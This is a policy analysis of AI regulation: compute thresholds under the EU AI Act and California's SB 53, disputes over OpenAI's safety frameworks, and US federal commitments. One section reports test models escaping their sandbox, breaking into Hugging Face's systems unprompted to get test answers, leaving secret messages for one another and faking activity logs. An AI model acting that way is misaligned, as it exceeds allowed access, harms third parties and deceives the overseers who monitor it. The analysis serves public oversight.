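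Confusing total operations with operations per second is like confusing a distance with a speed. A computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second reaches 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. A cluster half as fast takes about 23 days, and the law treats the resulting model the same way. If the threshold were 10^26 operations per second, a developer would need about 100 billion H100 chips running at full speed to reach it, so the law would cover no one.

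One reason for the confusion may be that regulators use both units. Executive Order 14110 also required reports on large computing clusters, defined by a speed of 10^20 operations per second. California's SB 53 correctly refers to "integer or floating-point operations", but its phrase "quantity of computing power" could mislead a reader who thinks of power as a rate. The error in the committee's analysis has no legal effect by itself, but an official who repeated it could not work out which companies the law covers.

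### What the count leaves out

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, is the clearest gap in the threshold. The European Commission tells developers to leave the computation that trained the large model out of the small model's total. But they have to count the computation used to generate training data that isn't public, including data they throw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts.

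Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above generates a trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10^23 operations. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on the text takes another 1.2 × 10^23. The total is 9.2 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, even though the large model's own training was well above that threshold. If the developer had instead merged the large model's weights into the new one, it would have had to count the large model's training as well, which would have put the new model over the threshold.

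Counting all of the larger model's training compute would also be wrong, since the smaller model may have acquired only some of its abilities. New York's legislators tried to address this with a separate category for distilled models but later dropped it. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. After the main training run on text, a developer can have the model attempt tasks and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. SB 53 and the EU's rules both count this computation, which can be substantial, but an outsider who applies the formula to the original training text will miss it. The EU excludes the training of separate models that score the attempts, so a developer has to work out for itself which computation inside one large training system to leave out.

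No threshold counts the computation a model uses to answer, although two copies with identical training can achieve very different results if one has longer to work. Companies have reasons to use their chips for answering. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a training run of 10^27 operations would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

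Better training methods also let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations. The EU excludes computation that improves a model only through what researchers learn from it, and SB 53 counts only computation used to train the model and its predecessors. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^25 operations on experiments and finds a way to halve the operations needed for training. It can then use 6 × 10^25 operations to match a model that would have taken 1.2 × 10^26, and stay below SB 53's threshold of 10^26, although a measure of effective compute would have accounted for the improvement.

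Finally, the operation count is of little use for judging specialised models. Epoch AI searched for biology, audio and game-playing models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. In his veto of SB 1047, Governor Newsom objected that small models can also be dangerous. His objection was strongest for specialised models, and the executive order's separate threshold for biological data would have partly addressed it.

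### When someone modifies a model

Developers rarely stop working on a model after its first training run. SB 53 counts the compute used in the original run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies later, so a company can't stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages. New York's amended law also counts later fine-tuning, and Illinois took most of its law's text from California's.

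The rule is less clear when a second company does the later work. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on it to pass the threshold. If a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own, the result, at 1.1 × 10^26, appears to be a frontier model. But on the most natural reading neither company is a frontier developer, since neither used 10^26 operations. If the first company's operations instead counted toward the second company's total, anyone who lightly fine-tuned a large enough model would be a frontier developer.

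The EU treats everything the original developer does after the start of the main training run as work on the same model. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes responsible for the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

For the 400-billion-parameter example, the limit is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. Not knowing the figure would make the limit more than three times stricter in this example, which gives companies a reason to ask for it.

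SB 1047 would have set a fixed compute threshold for when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it. The European Commission sets its threshold relative to the original model's training compute, on the grounds that training on a given amount of new data takes more computation in a larger model. A fixed threshold would let people change a small model drastically without becoming responsible for it.

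But a third is a very high threshold if the concern is safety, since 1% of the original training compute is almost certainly enough to remove a model's refusals. The Commission argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the limit will change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the removal of refusals. That is a sensible division of responsibility, although it leaves the person who removes the refusals without any duties under this part of the Act.

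### How many models exceed each line

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models exceed the compute thresholds. In May 2026, CSIS used Epoch AI's data to count three models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. A separate Epoch AI list, which stops at mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that might be. Neither count includes models released in the second half of 2026.

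Epoch AI and CSIS disagree about which models pass the American threshold. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 below it, at 6.4 × 10^25. The list also gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which is above the threshold, but CSIS doesn't count that model. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, GPT-4.5 could be on either side of the threshold.

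The uncertainty affects which companies have duties. CSIS concluded that SB 53's main requirements would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, not Anthropic or Google. If the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is right, Anthropic is covered too. The law doesn't require developers to disclose their training compute, so the public can't tell which companies are covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had warned that when companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, many may conclude that it doesn't. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25, and must state its estimate and method.

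In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. These figures exclude variants built on the same training run. CSIS counted only three models in May 2026, well below the projected path, perhaps because developers have shifted computation away from the largest runs, but also because they disclose less.

### The case for a first filter

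The California Report recommended compute as an initial filter, and the main advantage of using it this way is timing. A company knows its planned compute when it sets its budget, but it learns what a model can do only after training and how many people will use it only after release. Compute is therefore one of the few measures that can trigger a duty before or during training. A Commission spokesperson quoted by The Stack said companies should find the compute test fairly easy to apply.

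This argument supports the EU's threshold better than the American ones. SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training, but most of SB 53's requirements concern company documents, releases and incidents. For those requirements, legislators could have waited for better evidence about each model.

A first filter also needs a second stage. In American banking, for example, regulators pay extra attention to banks with at least $250 billion in assets, but smaller banks still have a regulator. Under the state laws, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations has none of the duties that apply to frontier models, and no official can bring it under them after seeing what it can do. The compute threshold is therefore both the first filter and the last, a role the California Report thought it was unsuited for.

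The states also apply a revenue test, which can only exempt companies from the main duties. The California Report objects that tests of company size cover firms that are only trying out AI and miss small firms with risky models. The compute threshold addresses the first problem but not the second.

California's revenue test includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a large company can't avoid it by putting its AI work in a subsidiary. The revenue of an investor without control doesn't count, however large its stake. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a startup whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, even if it had trained one of the world's most capable models in the meantime.

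### Designation and capability tests

The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers evidence such as benchmark results, the size of the model and its training data, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. This power could cover a distilled model or an unusually efficient one. But officials must first notice the model, and the resulting duties begin only when the developer learns of the decision, which may be long after release.

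Designation also shows that the Act's underlying test is how capable a model is relative to the most advanced models, and that passing 10^25 only creates a presumption that a model meets it. A developer can rebut the presumption with benchmark results or forecasts, but not by pointing to its safeguards, because the test concerns what the model can do. The developer's duties continue while the European Commission decides. The Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve, so a developer whose model is just over the compute threshold and well behind the leaders should have a good case for exemption. That would ease the worry about hundreds of models passing 10^25, though each exemption takes paperwork and an official's time.

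A compute threshold determines whether a law applies to a developer without relying on the developer's own capability tests. A developer that had to run a dangerous-capability test to find out whether the law applied would have a reason to run a weak one. Under a compute threshold, the harder task of measuring capability falls to companies that already have a duty to do it properly. Capability tests do address the actual concern, and the California Report called thresholds based on them promising, but it also raised the question of which evaluations were trustworthy enough.

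### Who can change the number

| Text | Compute threshold | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Department of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26, plus a cost above $100 million | A state agency for compute, every year from 2027 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
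| New York's amended RAISE Act | 10^26 | Legislature; the new state office can recommend changes from 2028 |

The Commission has the broadest power among the laws in force. It can adjust the figure through a delegated act, a rule that it adopts itself but that the European Parliament or the member states can block. It can also add other benchmarks and indicators. Its one-third rule for modifications is easier still to change, because it appears in guidelines that only explain how the Commission reads the Act. (For the same reason, a court could reject it.)

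California's officials can only advise, but the law gives them good criteria. The Department of Technology must consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple that is to determine and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria come almost unchanged from the three practical considerations in the California Report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection understood that the department could also propose a different kind of test, such as one based on capabilities. The department must also align with any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow.

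As training runs grow, more models cross a fixed compute threshold, including many that are no longer near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. But there is also a reason to lower it, because more efficient training makes models below the threshold more capable.

The law could instead define the threshold relative to the largest known training run. Epoch AI projects that about 11 notable models released in 2030 will be trained with more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run, a manageable number for a regulator. But a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2027 would be just as able to do so in 2030, when a relative threshold might no longer cover it. A relative threshold is a good way to find models whose abilities nobody has seen before, but the law would need a fixed test for abilities that testers already know to be dangerous.

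## Company safety policies once the law requires companies to follow them

SB 53 requires developers above its compute and revenue thresholds to follow their own published frameworks. Since January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks. A judge may have to interpret wording that safety teams, in many cases, wrote before any law depended on it, for colleagues who could ask them what it meant.

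### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built mainly to write software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the warning level on all three of the company's hacking tests.

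*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its safety framework required. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. OpenAI answered that the safeguards apply only when a model with High cyber capability also has long-range autonomy, by which it means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a serious cyberattack, without a person directing them. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

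The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For each level of capability, the table has separate columns for the threshold, the associated risk and "risk-specific safeguard guidelines". In the row for High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model with both cyber capability and autonomy might get past the company's monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and so undermine the company's control of every other risk.

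OpenAI's reading makes sense if the risk column limits the safeguards column. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promises safeguards that sufficiently minimise "the associated risk", and it associates this risk only with autonomous models. On this reading, a model that isn't autonomous doesn't pose the risk, so it doesn't need the safeguards.

Two other passages fit the Midas Project's reading better. In a separate table, OpenAI lists long-range autonomy as a research topic and plans to respond to it by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any tracked area. If the cyber row also applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little to that requirement. OpenAI also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough. Under the framework, then, the argument that a model is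 too limited to cause harm by itself was already part of the safeguards review, not a reason to skip it.

The argument would also have been hard to prove. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Its results were mixed. The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI's own exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and wrote that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

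OpenAI applied two different standards of proof. It treated the model as High because it could not rule out High capability, but treated the model as lacking autonomy because OpenAI did not yet have evidence of autonomy. Under the first standard, the weakness of the tests would have been a reason to apply the safeguards.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and promised to clarify the wording in future versions. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel at Encode, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project has the stronger case on the text alone, although OpenAI may well have intended what it says it did. A safety team could easily write a table like this one, with the reason for a rule in one cell and the rule in the next, without asking whether the reason limits the rule.

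SB 53 has no rule for resolving such an ambiguity. Its good-faith exception covers misleading statements, but not a company's sincere misreading of its own framework. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by rewriting the sentence before the release and publishing its reasons, as the law allows. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

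The Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It did not say which reading it thought was right.

### The Hugging Face breach and the "Critical" threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently without anyone instructing them to. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that several experts thought the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified good enough safeguards and security controls.

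A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The breach does not establish the first. The models used previously unknown flaws, but a single episode can't show that they could do the same across many critical systems. Johnston thought a plain reading put the models at Critical, but also pointed out that the threshold might require more severe flaws, such as ones that give an attacker control of an operating system.

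The second fits much better. Nobody had given the models even the general goal of attacking Hugging Face, and they chose to do so to get the answers to their test. But the threshold also requires a new strategy and well-defended targets, and it has no measure for either. OpenAI had turned off its filters for dangerous cyber activity during the test, but it could not use this to discount the result, because the framework measures what a model can do when it does not refuse. The evidence therefore points towards Critical but does not settle the question.

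OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model called Astra. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) distinguishes Astra from the unreleased model involved in the breach, so the announcement did not resolve the earlier question.

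OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI had also put its largest planned run on hold. Much of the work on Astra stopped until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, but some training and testing continued under the new security rules. Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on whether those rules amount to safeguards of a "Critical standard". OpenAI called them its strictest level but did not say they met that standard.

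### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

SB 53 does not require companies to report reaching a danger threshold, so the duty to report depended on whether the breach fit one of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the breach against each kind in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

Two of the four, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or injury. The breach caused neither, although OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models in the ordinary sense.

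The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The conduct fits this definition, since the law's list includes cyberattacks with no meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the incident does not qualify, because the damage fell far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

The remaining category, a model's deception of its developer, counts only if it happens outside a test designed to draw it out and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the exception for tests probably didn't apply to the breach, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills rather than deception. They were less sure that the models had deceived anyone, since the models might just have used every available means to solve the task. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because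 the actual damage was so far from a catastrophe.

Later evidence strengthened the case for deception. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a late-August report by METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is hard to explain as mere persistence. There is also a reasonable argument that the episode met the law's standard on catastrophic risk. The models had already done two of the three things that the law treats as routes to catastrophe, and the law requires only that the episode *demonstrate* a higher risk, even if no catastrophe came close.

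The state took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August, before METR and Redwood published their findings, that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

According to the agency that receives the reports, then, OpenAI did not have to file one. The company did disclose the breach publicly. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* dates the attack to 11 July and OpenAI's announcement to 21 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also reports that OpenAI revealed the breach itself and that no California rule required it to. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI also told the state privately, because developers submit reports confidentially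 through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* and the law exempts those reports from public records requests.

The voluntary disclosures left gaps. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well the company had responded. A mandatory report might not have filled these gaps, since SB 53 requires little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. Arnold and Llerena's strongest objection is that a developer may not know whether its model deceived it until someone investigates, yet the law imposes no duty to report until the developer has established deception.

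Even without a reporting duty, OpenAI can still face other claims. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the breach. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published a multistate letter criticising OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. A company can also violate SB 53 by breaking its own framework, but someone must first establish which document is the framework.

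### Which document the law enforces

Press accounts conflict on whether the commitments in the Preparedness Framework are legally binding. In February, Nolan reported the Midas Project's view that they were, but in July called the framework a voluntary commitment.

Both could be right for their dates. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself as OpenAI's frontier AI framework under California law and as the public summary of the framework OpenAI needs under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, including where it goes beyond the law. It is less certain which document was OpenAI's legal framework before May. In February, OpenAI reportedly based its defence on what the Preparedness Framework meant, and did not argue that the law excluded that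 document.

Anthropic also has two documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework published in December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The compliance framework's title and its date, days or weeks before SB 53 took effect, suggest that Anthropic wrote it for that law. Stelling and colleagues considered the older policy more comprehensive and scored that instead. They mention no separate compliance document for Google DeepMind or Meta when explaining which documents they scored, so the legal status of those companies' policies is less clear.

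SB 53 still applies to voluntary policies in part, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If OpenAI announced that it was following the Preparedness Framework when it knew that it was not, the Attorney General could act. But if OpenAI openly broke a promise in that document, and the promise was not also in the framework that SB 53 requires, the law would probably provide no penalty.

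OpenAI's two documents show what a company puts in each.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest cyber level | Critical | Tier 3, in nearly identical words |
| What happens at that level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No separate promise to halt |
| Safeguards for each level | In the same table as the thresholds | General list, with none assigned to a level |
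| Threshold for AI that improves itself | Includes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | No figure |
| Harmful manipulation | Left out | Included, with no tiers yet |
| Models used only inside the company | Includes significant new agents | Included "in some cases" |
| Oversight | Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework | Legal department oversees updates |

The legal document keeps the thresholds for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons almost word for word, but it has no equivalent of the column that caused the dispute in February. It lists no safeguards for Tier 2, so nobody could accuse OpenAI of ignoring them.

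The verbs are weaker in places. OpenAI's risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", and OpenAI "may solicit" outside experts. The earlier document was also flexible about outsiders, promising to involve them only if OpenAI judged that a model warranted deeper testing and a test was available and feasible. OpenAI still commits not to deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It also says that a model with acceptable risk may continue in development, which implies some limit on developing models with unacceptable risk but does not promise one.

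The breach shows how hard it would be to enforce some of the descriptions. OpenAI's listed security measures include running models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections "by default". The models that attacked Hugging Face were in a sandbox that failed, but OpenAI had described the sandbox without promising that it would hold. OpenAI also says in the document that it continuously monitors its environments, but in August it wrote that its earlier monitoring of models had not covered every training run that used tools. A court would first have to decide whether these statements conflict, or whether "monitoring" means watching the computers in one and reading the models' reasoning in the other.

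EU law also made OpenAI's document broader. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the EU code requires signatories to consider the risk of harmful manipulation, so the document covers the topic again. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

### Changes at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

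Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and found that several commitments had become less exact. Version 2.0 included a threshold for AI that sped up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gave no figure. It also merged two cyber thresholds, which had numerical benchmarks, into one general definition.

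Under version 2.0, the company's safety case for a model (its argument that the model is safe enough) "will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models, but under version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". When deciding whether to release a model under version 3.0, the company may also consider how much risk the model adds beyond what competitors' models pose.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. In 2023 the company had called such a pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Stelling and colleagues contrast this revision with Google DeepMind's because Anthropic published extensive reasons for its change, but they do not judge whether those reasons were good.

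Meta did not revise its framework during the study. The framework is fairly specific about threats, describing scenarios such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network. It is less firm on safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta committed to stress-testing safeguards only for models it was not considering for external release, which excludes the models most people will use.

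### How the frameworks score

The same study, first published in December 2025, scored the frameworks that 12 companies had published after the Seoul summit. Stelling and colleagues took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. A company could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that its framework did not mention the matter. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results.

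| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 companies | Best score on each criterion, combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 23% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 20% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 15% | 12% | 20% | 75% |

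The remaining scores ranged from 24% for G42, an Emirati company, to 8% for Cohere. SaferAI, which published the study, had helped write G42's framework. No company scored above 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept.

The totals are low partly because the scoring compares companies that have had a few years to develop these practices with nuclear power, which has had decades. The last column of the table better shows what is possible now, because it combines the best commitment that any of the 12 companies had already made on each criterion. A company that copied all of these would score three times the median. It would gain most in governance, where it could borrow from other industries. For analysing risk, the combined score is only 39%, which suggests that good methods may not exist yet.

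The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company can score well with thresholds set too high to matter, while a careful company that writes little down can score badly. Stelling and colleagues also gave lower marks for conditional verbs such as "may", so the study measures how firmly companies have committed themselves better than it measures how safe they are. They concluded that current frameworks work better for internal use than for holding companies to account. California and New York both rely on frameworks for accountability, and the auditors in Illinois will too.

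### Why the wording loosened

One explanation is that legal exposure makes companies write vaguer policies. Lawyers have an obvious reason to soften a phrase like "halt further development" in a document that the Attorney General can enforce. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework fits this explanation best. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements", put its legal department in charge of updates, and left out the promise to halt and the safeguards for each threshold.

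Some of this may have a more innocent explanation. Under the EU code, the document is only a public summary and the AI Office must receive the full framework, so OpenAI may have given European officials details that it left out of the public version. In California, however, the document is the framework itself, so the state can enforce only what it contains.

In other cases, the timing is evidence against the legal explanation. Google DeepMind loosened its thresholds in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments in August 2025, before California's legislature had passed the final bill. This timing isn't conclusive, because companies might have been preparing for the law, and the EU's duties also began that August. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy about two months after publishing a separate compliance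 document. If that document is its legal framework, California could no longer directly enforce the promise, and fear of penalties would be a weak reason to remove it.

The scores also fit the theory poorly. Cohere, Naver and Magic, which had three of the vaguest frameworks, have probably never trained a model large enough for SB 53 to cover. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had much more reason to expect enforcement, scored highest. This is weak evidence against the theory, because Anthropic and OpenAI also have larger safety teams and the study scored documents written before the law took effect. Still, it shows that companies can write vague policies without legal pressure to do so.

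Competition explains the lost promises to pause more directly. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally, which disadvantages a company most when its rivals continue. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change, avoided meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stayed more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's new rule on competitors' models has the same general purpose. When several companies measure their risk against one another, each can lower its standards a little in response to the others.

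OpenAI's behaviour after the breach is also consistent with competitive pressure. The company had lobbied against SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that in August it asked the state to require monitoring and stronger security while developers train and test their models. OpenAI had just adopted such measures itself, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. A law would impose similar costs on its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such a law could create a "moat" against smaller developers, but accepted that the protections might also be necessary. The disadvantage to smaller developers would be limited if the new duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB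 53's main duties do.

Companies made other changes because they had learned more. OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they had played no part in its decisions, and it divided autonomy into several abilities that need different tests. Neither change made the framework less useful. Google DeepMind's removal of the doubling in research speed is harder to explain this way. A company that had learned more would probably replace a bad figure with a better one, unless it had found that nobody could measure the increase in speed at all.

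SB 53 makes it easier to tell these explanations apart, because a company must publish its reasons when it materially changes the framework the law requires. Stelling and colleagues had complained that without such reasons outsiders could not distinguish learning from backsliding. OpenAI has accordingly promised to publish a log of changes to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days. This requirement does not cover separate voluntary policies, which is where OpenAI's promise to halt development appears and where Anthropic's promise to pause appeared. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, and California does not require the company to explain what it removes.

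## The US federal government: promises that stayed voluntary

The federal government required frontier developers to report on their models before any state did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of models above a compute threshold to tell the government how they protected the weights and what their red-team tests had found. A month earlier, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) had presented the companies' voluntary promises as steps to take now while the administration "moves urgently on regulatory action".

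President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the duty lasted about fifteen months. A president can cancel a predecessor's order alone, whereas repealing SB 53 would take a vote of California's legislature. The companies have since made further promises to the federal government about testing and audits, but Congress has not turned any of them into law.

### Testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the federal government. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it, a change CSIS treats as one sign of a wider retreat from the language of safety. Its testing nonetheless expanded in 2026, when it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under these agreements, CAISI staff assess a model's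 capabilities and their implications for national security before the model is released to the public. No statute obliges developers to sign, and the testing is third-party evaluation rather than a compliance audit.

That nearly changed in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that had reportedly found thousands of flaws in major operating systems on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Such a rule would have put the burden of proof on the developer, as the first version of SB 1047 did.

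The order Trump signed at the start of June created a voluntary framework instead. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, certain frontier developers can share models with the government before release so that officials can assess them for national security and cybersecurity. A company can decline without breaking any rule. Definitions also matter less here than in the state laws, because they can only determine whom the government invites, not who is liable.

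The government kept some compulsory powers under older laws. On 12 June, days after the voluntary order, it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, after several companies' models had broken into outside systems during tests that summer, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has one page of text and one page of signatures. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it, though both had signed the White House list in 2023.

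The document is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Researchers usually reserve "super intelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, but *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that here it just means AI. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", so an official document about super intelligence could now concern any AI system, such as a spam filter.

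Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the four "layers" that each company agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack or access systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
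- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The first layer improves on much of state law by covering training, which matters because the Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. The board committee is also new, since SB 53 requires only a description of internal governance.

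The third layer is the weak one. The wording "auditor or evaluator" makes two different jobs interchangeable, so a company could hire an accounting firm to check its procedures and never let an outside expert attack the model. The outsider also assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", which presumably means as the company intended. If a company's monitoring software searches for ten known hacking techniques and a model invents an eleventh, the software will miss it while still operating as intended. The signatories also set no capability thresholds and did not repeat the promise that all or most of them made in Seoul to hold back a model whose risks they could not control.

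Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text. The reproduced portion does not define a frontier model, auditor independence, or unintended access. It also does not commit the companies to publishing any results, although they predict that the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology.

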